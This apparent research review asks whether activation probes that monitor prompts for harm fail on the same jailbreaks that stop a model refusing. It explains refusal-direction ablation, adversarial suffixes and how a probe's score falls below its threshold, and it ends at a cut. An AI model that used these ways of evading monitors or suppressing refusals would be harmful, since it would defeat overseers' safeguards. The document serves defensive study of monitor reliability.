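# Do activation probes fail on the same jailbreaks that stop a language model from refusing?

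## What would it mean for a probe and a model's refusals to fail together?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text in reply to a prompt. Some people ask them for harmful things, such as working malware or help with a biological weapon. Developers train the models to refuse these requests. The training usually works, but people keep finding ways around it, so developers also run monitors that check each prompt regardless of how the model would reply.

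An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. It is among the monitors that need the least extra computation, because the model has already done nearly all of it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google runs such probes in Gemini. Because a probe depends on the model's internal state, a prompt that disturbs that state enough to stop a refusal might also look harmless to the probe, and both protections would fail at once.

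### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the "residual stream". Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. Part of each layer, called attention, moves information between token positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, adds a token to the text, and repeats.

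An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. The position a probe uses matters because information in these models flows only forward through the text, so an activation can't reflect later tokens. As Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) point out in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, the last token of the user's instruction is therefore the first place where an activation can reflect the whole request. A few formatting tokens, identical for every prompt, follow it and open the model's turn to reply. The model generates the first token of its reply from the last of these positions, so the activation there has to carry whatever determines how the reply begins.

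### Refusals, and prompts that get past them

Refusal comes from a later stage of training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method, in which developers fine-tune a model on harmful queries paired with refusals. The model learns to associate refusing with linguistic cues in those queries. Some of these cues are harmless, so models trained this way also refuse innocent questions.

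The opposite error, answering a harmful request, is the dangerous one. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked the model o3 for the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic charge in two ways. o3 answered fully when the question was worded as a bare engineering calculation, but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently, with a reward that multiplies a reply's helpfulness by its safety, so the model can earn credit for a partial, high-level answer. Such answers make it harder to sort replies into refusals and non-refusals.

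A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates the seed prompt, which is the original hazardous request, from the attack prompt, which is the same request after an adversarial transformation such as role-play or encoding. A jailbreak test measures how much the model's safety behaviour degrades between the two. The transformation can be as mild as a change of wording. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, produced blunt, direct and indirect versions of each of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent the same. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones.

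### What a probe computes

The simplest probe is linear. It has one weight for each number in the activation h, plus a constant b. Its score is w·h + b, where w is the list of weights and w·h is the sum of each number in h times its weight. For example, if h = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Geometrically, w gives a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

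Researchers find w and b by running labelled prompts through the model, recording the activations, and adjusting the weights until harmful prompts score high and harmless ones low. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, convert the score to a value between 0 and 1 (the 1.5 above becomes about 0.82) and penalise the probe for confident mistakes. A prompt has many tokens, so a probe also needs a rule for choosing or combining their activations. Some probes use the activation at a single token. Others average over all the tokens, which works badly on long prompts because the harmless text outweighs a short dangerous passage.

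A probe gives each prompt a score and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. The share of harmful prompts above the threshold is the true-positive rate, also called recall, and the share of harmless prompts above it is the false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. In practice, people usually choose an acceptable false-positive rate first and set the threshold to match, because even a 1% rate would flag 10,000 prompts a day on a service that handles a million harmless ones. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and kept those thresholds for all the harmful requests.

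Many papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose 5% of harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt and the other 95% score below every harmful prompt. The AUROC is 0.95, but a threshold that allows 1% false positives is higher than every harmful prompt's score, so the detector catches none of them.

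*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports something close to this. A linear probe trained on the middle layer of Vicuna-7B, a small open model, separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.93. It blocked none of the prompts the paper's attack produced, because the attack moved the probe's score into the range of benign prompts. The attacker knew about the probe and searched for prompts it would score as benign, which is a harder test for a probe than a jailbreak aimed only at the refusal.

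### Why the two might fail on the same prompt

The model's reply depends on the prompt only through its activations, so a jailbreak that turns a refusal into an answer must change the activations somewhere. If it changes the activation at the probe's position from h to h + δ, the score of a linear probe with weight vector w changes by w·δ. If δ is at right angles to w, the score doesn't change and the probe still flags the prompt. If δ points against w, the score falls as the refusal disappears. This would happen automatically if w lay along the direction in activation space that controls refusal.

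The algebra doesn't show which case is typical, but the worry that a probe and a model's refusals will fail together is at least plausible. Alotaibi and Ahmed observe that safeguards wrapped around a language model operate on the same object even when they share no training data. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warned that their own probes are part of the model under attack.

A text classifier avoids this problem. It is a separate model that takes in the text of the prompt or reply and computes its own activations, so a δ in the protected model doesn't directly affect it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. A separate model can still share the protected model's weakness to polite, indirect wording. All four text classifiers in Karne's experiment flagged fewer requests as the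 wording softened, while Gemma answered more of them.

### Counting joint failures

People who recommend several layers of defence often reason by multiplying the layers' failure probabilities. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example: if ten safety techniques each fail with probability 0.1, and they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. Engineers have long known that the independence assumption is fragile. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites, among other precedents, work by Knight and Leveson, who measured how the assumption failed in multi-version programming, where separate teams write the same program in the hope that their bugs will differ.

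A joint failure is a harmful request that the model answers and the probe misses. The model and probe "fail together" if the probe's miss rate is higher on the harmful requests the model answers than on all harmful requests. If the two rates are equal, a successful jailbreak doesn't make a probe miss more likely.

Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful requests, a model answers 100 and a probe misses 50. These totals don't determine how many requests get past both. If the failures are independent, the probe misses about 5% of the 100 answered requests, the same as its overall rate, so about 5 requests get past both. If the failures overlap completely, the model answers all 50 requests that the probe misses, so 50 get past both.

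| How the failures overlap | Joint failures | Probe's miss rate on answered requests | Answered requests the probe flags | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 5% | 95 | 0 |
| Partial | 20 | 20% | 80 | 0.23 |
| Complete | 50 | 50% | 50 | 0.69 |

In every row, the model refuses 90% of the attempts and the probe catches 95%. Testing the two separately would give the same figures whether they failed together on 5 attempts or 50.

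The last column comes from an identity that Alotaibi and Ahmed use. If the two layers fail at rates p₁ and p₂, the joint failure rate is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where ρ is the correlation between the failures. Multiplying the rates is correct only when ρ = 0. When failures are rare, a correlation of only 0.23 is enough to quadruple the number of requests that get through, compared with ρ = 0. Even if the model fails on every request the probe misses, ρ reaches only 0.69, because the model fails twice as often as the probe. The conditional miss rate is therefore easier to interpret than the correlation.

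Even with complete overlap, the probe would still be of some use, because it would stop half of the harmful requests that the model answers. But that is far below the 95% that readers might expect from its headline accuracy.

In Karne's data, a linear probe trained on Gemma's activations flagged 43% of the 647 indirectly worded requests. It flagged 67% of the requests Gemma refused and 21% of the 340 Gemma answered, so it missed 57% of all the requests and 79% of the answered ones. The probe and Gemma's refusals failed together on roughly 269 requests, compared with about 194 if their failures had been independent. The probe's AUROC on the same requests was 0.91.

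Three details decide whether a count like this means anything.

A probe and a model's refusals fail together only if the same prompt gets past both. If one wording of a request gets past the refusals and a different wording gets past the probe, that is not a joint failure. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the literature, and an earlier version of their own work, blurred this distinction. They also distinguish joint failure from the result of an attack on the whole system, which no count on a fixed set of prompts can predict.

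The count also depends on what counts as an answer. Karne drew eight replies per prompt and counted the prompt as answered if at least one reply complied. Mishra and colleagues drew a single reply and counted it as an answer if it contained no stock refusal phrases. They then found that many of these replies hedged, left out the harmful part, or refused in other words. When a probe flags such a reply, it is counted as catching a jailbreak that had not really worked.

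Some harmful requests are easier than others to get past any safeguard, so a high count of joint failures does not establish their cause. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice against a model with no added defences, the two runs succeeded on similar requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of their seven safeguards clearly exceeded that correlation. More joint failures than independence would predict are a problem for whoever runs the system, whatever the cause, but attributing them to the network that the probe and the refusals share requires further evidence, ideally from inside the model.

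### Three ways to ask whether the probe still works

Researchers who look inside the model have asked at least three different questions, and the answers to these questions are easy to confuse.

**Is harm still represented?** This depends only on whether the model's activations still differ between harmful and harmless requests after a successful jailbreak, at any layer or position. A probe that misses the jailbreak doesn't show that the difference is gone, since the information may lie along a direction that the probe ignores. Finding one direction that still separates the two groups of prompts shows that harm is still represented, at least for those prompts.

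A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and in a well-behaved model the harmful examples are mostly the ones the model refuses. Mishra and colleagues write the probe's score as aJ + bP plus noise, where J is a judgment of the request (its topic, the act it asks for and its context) and P is the model's plan, meaning its propensity to refuse. On ordinary prompts J and P rise and fall together, so a probe that mostly measures P passes every standard test. If a jailbreak leaves the model fully willing to answer, P is low and that probe has nothing to detect, even if the model represents the harm well. Probes can also learn something unrelated to J or P. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes, which read an early layer, separated two collections of harmless text better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

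Harmful requests can score higher than benign ones on a probe and still fall below a usable detection threshold. Karne estimated a harmfulness direction in Gemma and measured where requests fell along it, in standard deviations of ordinary benign prompts. Refused requests averaged between +3.1 and +4.9, depending on how blunt they were, while answered requests averaged +1.2 to +1.5. The model still distinguished the answered requests from benign prompts, and the score reflected the difference. But the threshold for a 1% false positive rate was +2.1, higher than most of the answered requests scored, so a monitor using it missed most of them.

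Karne tried lowering the threshold, but even at a 10% false-positive rate, the probe missed half of the indirectly worded requests that Gemma answered. An operator also can't rely on a false-positive rate measured on different data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of benign requests that merely sounded harmful.

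## How does one direction control refusal, and would a probe depend on it?

A jailbreak that suppresses refusal also lowers a linear probe's score if the probe's weights point along a direction that controls refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one such direction in the residual stream of each of 13 open chat models. Removing it stopped the model refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families and had up to 72 billion parameters.

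### Finding and removing the direction

Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions from public test sets such as AdvBench, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. They ran both sets through a model and recorded the activations at the formatting tokens that follow each instruction. At each layer and position, they computed the difference in means, which is the average activation on the harmful instructions minus the average on the harmless ones. If the two averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), the difference would be (4, 0), and dividing it by its length would give the unit vector (1, 0).

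The subtraction gives one candidate direction for each combination of layer and position. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five of these formatting tokens, which gives up to 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested the effects of adding and removing each one, using another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They picked the candidate whose removal suppressed refusal the most, provided that adding it induced refusal and removing it barely changed the model's output on harmless instructions. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might do little more than block particular words. For Llama-3 8B, the chosen direction came from layer 12, at the first formatting token after the instruction.

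Directional ablation removes an activation's component along a direction. If r is the direction scaled to length 1, the component of an activation h along it is r·h, and the ablated activation is

h' = h − (r·h)r.

Taking the dot product of r with both sides gives r·h' = r·h − r·h = 0, so h' has no component along r. Arditi and colleagues applied this ablation at every layer and token position. Llama-3 8B refused 95% of harmful requests before the ablation and 1% after it. The models' scores on general benchmarks mostly held up, except on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

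Adding the difference-in-means vector only at the layer it came from made Gemma 7B refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

### What ablation does to a probe's score

Suppose a linear probe with weights w receives h' instead of h. Ablation doesn't affect the probe's constant term, so the threshold below absorbs it. The score becomes

w·h' = w·h − (r·h)(w·r).

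Removing the refusal direction r from a prompt's activation h lowers the probe's score by the product of r·h, which measures how strongly the prompt expresses that direction, and w·r, which measures how far the probe's weights w lie along it. For example, suppose a harmful prompt has w·h = 3 and r·h = 4, and the probe flags scores above 2. If w·r = 0, the score stays at 3 and the probe still flags the prompt. If w·r = 0.5, the score falls by 4 × 0.5 = 2, to 1, and the probe misses it. The probe starts to miss this prompt when w·r reaches 0.25. For a fixed positive w·r, the score falls most for prompts with the largest r·h, which tend to be the ones the model would have refused most firmly.

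In the extreme case, the probe is r itself. Every prompt then scores exactly 0 after ablation, so no threshold can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Some measured overlaps are small. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B with directions that separate moral from neutral text, and found a mean absolute cosine of 0.06. For a probe with weights of length 1, w·r is the cosine, so an overlap of 0.06 would lower the score in the example only from 3 to 2.76. After Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction, a probe for moral content still had perfect accuracy. This is encouraging, but the probe detected moral content in stories, not harmfulness in requests. It was also fitted after the ablation, so the result shows that the information survived, but not whether a probe trained beforehand would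 still find it.

The overlap can also vary with depth. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and a separate harmfulness direction peaks around layer 12 and drops in the late layers. A jailbreak that suppresses the refusal direction might therefore affect a probe at one layer much more than a probe at another.

The formula is exact only if the ablation happens at a single layer and the probe takes its input there. Ablating an earlier layer changes what all the later ones compute, which can change the probe's output even when w·r = 0. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports a second refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means one. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers, although by the single-layer algebra, neither ablation should affect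 the other direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found pairs of refusal directions that come close to meeting it. An operator could run the same test with a probe's weights as one of the pair, and would learn more from it than from the angle between w and r.

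### Do jailbreak prompts do the same thing?

Chatbot users can't ablate the refusal direction, but they can get a similar effect with a prompt. Arditi and colleagues tested an adversarial suffix, a seemingly nonsensical string that is found by automated search and appended to a request. Without a suffix, Qwen 1.8B's activations on harmful requests had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction. The similarity stayed high with a random suffix of the same length, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to roughly the level of harmless requests. With the adversarial suffix, the attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) that normally contributed most to the refusal direction attended mainly to the suffix instead of the request.

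In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) extended this test from one suffix on one small model to 10,000 suffixes on each of four models. For each suffix and prompt, they measured how far the suffix pushed the activation back along the refusal direction and how far it moved the activation at right angles to that direction. They used these measurements to predict which suffixes would work on prompts other than the ones they were made for. With the other features at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 in Qwen-2.5-3B and about 3 in Llama-3.2-1B. Push was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna-13B, where the prompt's position along the direction before any suffix was added mattered more.

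These results support Arditi and colleagues' account of suffixes, but they don't show how a probe would respond. Movement along r doesn't affect the score of a probe at right angles to r, but movement perpendicular to r can still lower it. Ball and colleagues measured the size of that perpendicular movement, but whether it would fool a probe depends on its direction.

The refusal direction also explains much less about how ordinary rewording affects jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues rephrased each prompt ten ways. Rephrasings further along the direction were harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2.

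### Would a probe learn harm or refusal?

The usual training data make a large overlap between w and r likely. Before taking their averages, Arditi and colleagues dropped the harmful instructions that the model answered and the harmless ones that it refused. This filtering makes sense for finding a clean refusal direction, but it leaves every harmful example refused and every harmless one answered, so subtracting the averages can't separate harmfulness from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might stand for something like "harm" or "danger". Later papers use both names for the same subtraction. Ball and colleagues, for example, define it as the refusal direction and then describe it as capturing the model's internal representation of harmfulness.

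A probe trained on the same examples has the same ambiguity. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the model represents the request as harmful and 0 otherwise, and the second is 3 if the model is about to refuse and 0 otherwise. The training examples are then (1, 3) and (0, 0). The difference in means gives a probe with weights (1, 3), and a threshold of 5 separates them perfectly.

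| Request | In the training data? | Activation | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | Yes | (1, 3) | 10 | Yes |
| Harmless, answered | Yes | (0, 0) | 0 | No |
| Harmful, answered | No | (1, 0) | 1 | No |
| Harmless, refused | No | (0, 3) | 9 | Yes |

The successful jailbreak scores above the harmless request that the model answered but below the threshold, the same pattern as in Karne's data. Weights of (1, 0) would classify all four rows correctly, but the first two rows give no reason to choose them.

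The remedy is to train on all four kinds of request and label each by whether it is harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it. Harmful requests that the model answers force the probe to put weight on harm. Harmless requests that the model refuses discourage the probe from relying on refusal, but they aren't enough alone. For example, a probe with weights of (1, 1) and a threshold of 3.5 classifies the first, second and fourth rows correctly but still misses the jailbreak.

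Harmless requests that a model refuses are easy to find. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a model refused 59% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, compared with 8% of ordinary ones. A harm probe gave the alarming prompts an average score of 0.23, compared with 0.98 for harmful prompts, so it was not just measuring refusal. Harmful requests that the model answers are harder to collect, because a well-trained model answers few of them unless someone jailbreaks it. If all the answered examples come from one kind of jailbreak, a probe could learn that jailbreak's style instead.

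Labels can also mix harmfulness with refusal. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) describes a harmfulness probe whose training set included harmful questions with helpful answers, labelled harmful, and harmful questions followed by refusals, labelled harmless. These labels make sense for judging a whole exchange, but they teach the probe to treat a refusal as evidence of safety. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) takes the difference in means between refused and non-refused prompts, which isolates refusal only if the two groups are equally harmful. In the toy example, comparing refused and answered requests that are all harmful gives (0, 3), which is refusal alone.

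Arditi and colleagues could test their direction by intervening on the model, whereas a probe is normally judged by how well it fits the labels. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) concedes that its own probe rests on correlation and doesn't meet the higher standard of a test by intervention. A direction that separates prompts well can still be an unreliable way to control behaviour. In the open reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B, *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* found that the refusal vector separated prompts better than two other directions did, yet was "causally brittle" as a means of changing behaviour.

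### Is there really only one refusal direction?

If several directions control refusal, a probe must avoid more than one of them to be independent of refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate difference in means for each of 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals to produce hate speech or help with crimes, as well as replies to incomplete questions and to questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

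At the strengths Joad and colleagues used, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of benign ones, whichever of the 11 directions they added. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. For instance, when they added the direction from questions that treat the model as a person, Gemma stressed in its replies that it wasn't human.

Removing the directions gave less uniform results. Removing any single-category direction made Gemma answer at most about 14% of the harmful prompts it had refused, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories made it answer 81%. A shared component would explain this. Suppose the 11 category directions share one component, their remaining parts are at right angles to each other, and every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5. Each direction then has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared component,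 but the average of all 11 has a cosine of 0.96 with it.

The low single-category figures are uncertain. In Llama-3 8B, Joad and colleagues' main safety direction flipped only 14% of refusals, while Arditi and colleagues cut refusal to 1% in the same model. Joad and colleagues used 32 prompts per class, compared with Arditi and colleagues' 128, and tested on a broader pool of prompts, so some of the gap may come from noisier directions or harder tests. Joad and colleagues also write that ablating the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 2% it flipped in Gemma on the pooled test.

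Wollschläger and colleagues have stronger evidence for several directions, because they searched for them by optimisation instead of averaging over prompts. They looked for sets of perpendicular directions whose positive mixtures, which together form a cone, all control refusal too. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective at controlling refusal as they added dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more representationally independent directions together suppressed refusal more than ablating the difference-in-means direction did.

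Prompts can also suppress these other directions. Wollschläger and colleagues trained adversarial suffixes to suppress one that was independent of the difference-in-means direction, and the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. A probe designed to avoid only Arditi and colleagues' direction would have no particular protection against such suffixes.

The earlier formula extends directly. Ablating k perpendicular unit vectors r₁, …, rₖ at one layer changes a probe's score to

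w·h' = w·h − (r₁·h)(w·r₁) − … − (rₖ·h)(w·rₖ).

Small overlaps can add up. If a prompt has a component of 2 along each of five directions, and the probe's overlap with each is 0.15, the total loss is 1.5. The score in the earlier example would fall from 3 to 1.5, below the threshold, even though no single overlap would cause a miss on its own.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested spaces of one to five dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One dimension was enough to induce or suppress safety refusals, and further dimensions added little. Different extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked comparably well. These results support Arditi and colleagues' practical claim that a single direction can control refusal, but they contradict the idea that this direction is unique.

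Wang and colleagues could not reliably control refusals unrelated to safety, even with five dimensions. They produced these refusals by instructing the model to refuse everything. They extracted the directions for these refusals from finished replies but the directions for safety refusals from prompts, which may explain part of the difference between the two results. Training may also matter. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with more varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and make ablating a single direction less effective.

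Most of this evidence comes from models that start answering immediately. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, which also affects whether they refuse. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B and reversed only 39% of refusals when they kept the chain of thought fixed. Removing the chain of thought raised this to 70%, and letting the model write a new one under steering raised it to 94%. A probe on the prompt computes its score before the chain of thought exists, so the score can't depend on what the reasoning adds to the refusal.

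## Do models represent harmfulness separately from refusal?

A linear probe can still detect harmful requests under a jailbreak that suppresses refusal if the model also represents harmfulness along a direction that the jailbreak doesn't change. As the toy example above suggests, one can look for such a direction by comparing harmful requests that the model answers with harmless requests that it refuses, because these are the only cases where harmfulness and refusal don't coincide. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in chat models from the Qwen and Llama families in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and found that the answer depends on which token position one examines.

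### Two positions, four groups of prompts

Zhao and colleagues compared the activation at the last token of the user's instruction with the activation at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few formatting tokens later. Both activations can reflect the complete request, so any difference comes from what the model computes between those two tokens.

They chose these positions because they had noticed early on that the model often stopped refusing a harmful instruction when they deleted the formatting tokens after it. The request itself was unchanged, which suggests that refusal partly forms while the model processes those tokens. The change could also be because the prompt, without its usual formatting, no longer looks like the conversations in which the model learned to refuse.

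They then collected four groups of plain instructions, with no jailbreaks among them: harmful ones the model refused, harmless ones it answered, harmful ones it answered, and harmless ones it refused. The two groups where the model behaved as intended served as reference clusters. For each prompt in the other two groups, they measured which cluster its activation was closer to. One version of the measure is

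s(h) = cos(h, c₁) − cos(h, c₂),

where c₁ is the centre of the refused harmful cluster and c₂ is the centre of the answered harmless cluster. If an activation has a cosine of 0.8 with c₁ and 0.6 with c₂, s is +0.2 and the prompt sits closer to the refused harmful requests.

| Group | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
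| Harmless, refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The model's activations cluster by whether the prompt is harmful at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model is about to refuse at the end of the whole prompt. A probe that uses the later position would therefore tend to miss the harmful requests that the model answers, even if its training labels described harm perfectly.

According to a forum summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues also checked every formatting token and the three tokens before them. Only the last token of the instruction placed both mismatched groups correctly in all the models, so a probe built on this result has only that position to use.

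The summary gives another possible explanation for the second column of the table. The clusters at the end of the prompt might still reflect harmfulness if the model misclassified the harmful requests it answered as harmless. Clustering can't rule this out, because an answered harmful request would fall in the same cluster whether or not the model had classified it correctly.

### What happens to the two scores in a jailbreak

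Zhao and colleagues used the cluster measure to give each prompt a harmfulness score from the end of the instruction and a refusal score from the end of the prompt. They call these scores the model's "beliefs". They computed both for jailbreak prompts that used adversarial suffixes, persuasive rewriting or ready-made templates. The refusal scores were negative overall, as expected for prompts that work, but the harmfulness scores of some jailbreak prompts stayed high.

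How reassuring this is depends on how many jailbreaks "some" covers, and on a change of wording between versions. In the July 2025 abstract of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, jailbreaks reduce refusal signals "without reversing" the harmfulness belief. The conference abstract changes this to "without suppressing", which is a stronger claim. If a jailbreak lowers a prompt's harmfulness score from 0.3 to 0.1, it has suppressed the score without reversing it, because the score is still positive. A probe with a threshold of 0.2 would now miss the prompt. Most of the harmful requests that Gemma answered in Karne's experiment were in this position.

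### Telling the two directions apart by intervention

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the instruction, subtracting the centre of the harmless cluster from the centre of the harmful one. They took the refusal direction from the end of the prompt, as Arditi and colleagues did. In their slides, Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2, although *HARC* found that the angle varies by layer in a later Llama model.

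However, a small cosine doesn't show what the new direction represents. When Zhao and colleagues added this direction to the activations of harmless instructions, the models refused them, and adding the refusal direction has the same effect. Wollschläger and colleagues had found refusal directions at right angles to the usual one, so the "harmfulness direction" could have been another of these.

Separating the two required a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to different words. In the reply inversion task, the prompt states what a user wants, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. In an ordinary chat, a model that recognises a harmful request is more likely to produce words of refusal. Here, recognising harm should make it produce an affirmative word. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a cake and a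 bomb:

| What the user wants to make | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Steering with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| A bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" (direction added) |

The cake results show that adding the harmfulness direction can make the model answer that a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", but that alone is weak evidence, because an intervention too small to have any effect would give the same result.

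The bomb example is more informative because adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", so the intervention was strong enough to affect the output. If the refusal direction had made the request seem more harmful, the model would have been even more likely to answer "Certainly". Instead, the direction seems to favour words of refusal whatever the question is. The harmfulness direction doesn't just favour agreement, since adding it in an ordinary chat produces refusals. Its effect depends on which answer a harmful request calls for in each setting, which is good evidence that it influences how the model assesses the request.

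The figure for this experiment plots a "refusal rate". Elsewhere in the forum summary, that term meant the share of replies containing stock phrases such as "Sorry". When a reader asked about the figure, one of the authors confirmed that in the inversion task the rate is the share of "No" answers, because the prompt allows only two answers. The reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. On that view, the refusal direction had failed to produce a real refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal at all.

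The author replied that the name is mainly a functional description. The direction makes the model output words that mean refusal in context, which is shallower than a decision to decline. The author also said that without the forced choice, the model might sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer with something like "No". So the experiment doesn't show whether these models have any higher-level representation of declining to answer. That matters less for a probe than the other result, that changing the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer about harm.

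Speaking of a single harmfulness direction may be misleading, however, because Zhao and colleagues found that the direction varies between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *harmfulness directions in olmo* likewise reports that subcategories of harm share a structured space but don't converge on one direction. A probe trained mostly on requests about weapons could therefore have little weight along the direction that marks fraud, and miss some requests about fraud even without a jailbreak.

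### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues used the clusters to build Latent Guard, a detector that classifies requests by the model's own representation of their harmfulness. They tested it on harmful prompts that had jailbroken the model, so its miss rate on those prompts is the conditional miss rate from the first section.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model that Meta fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. One test used persuasion prompts, which accompany a harmful request with an argument or a sympathetic reason for asking. On persuasion prompts that had worked on Qwen2, they report that Latent Guard scored 75% and Llama Guard 17.8%. For suffixes and templates, the other two kinds of jailbreak tested, they claim only that Latent Guard performed comparably to Llama Guard or better across the different methods. They say Latent Guard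 did especially well on persuasion prompts and on harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses.

The persuasion result is striking because the selection of prompts favours Llama Guard. Every prompt had already got past Qwen2's refusals, and Latent Guard depends on Qwen2's activations, but nobody had selected the prompts to fool Llama Guard. If Qwen2's representation of harm had failed whenever its refusals did, Latent Guard would have caught nothing.

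It still missed a quarter of the prompts. The 75% also can't be compared with the 21% for Karne's probe, because Karne fixed the false-positive rate, while the 75% measures accuracy on harmful prompts alone and so doesn't account for false alarms. Zhao and colleagues did check for false alarms on harmless requests, but the model had refused those requests, which makes them an unusual sample of what people ask a chatbot.

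Retraining a model can also stop it from refusing. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the harmfulness representation barely changed, so Latent Guard still worked on models that no longer refused. According to their project page, the refusal score barely changed either. If that is right, the fine-tuned models still represented refusal internally when they answered these requests, and the fine-tuning must have changed how later computation used that representation. Either way, the experiment shows that a model can stop refusing without losing the information a probe needs. But chatbot users can't retrain the model, and the experiment gives little evidence about how a clever prompt would affect that information.

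### Does the harmfulness direction depend on the last token?

Measurements at the last token of an instruction can be misleading because the residual stream there includes that token's embedding. If harmful and harmless instructions tend to end in different tokens, subtracting their average activations gives a direction that partly separates the instructions by their last token.

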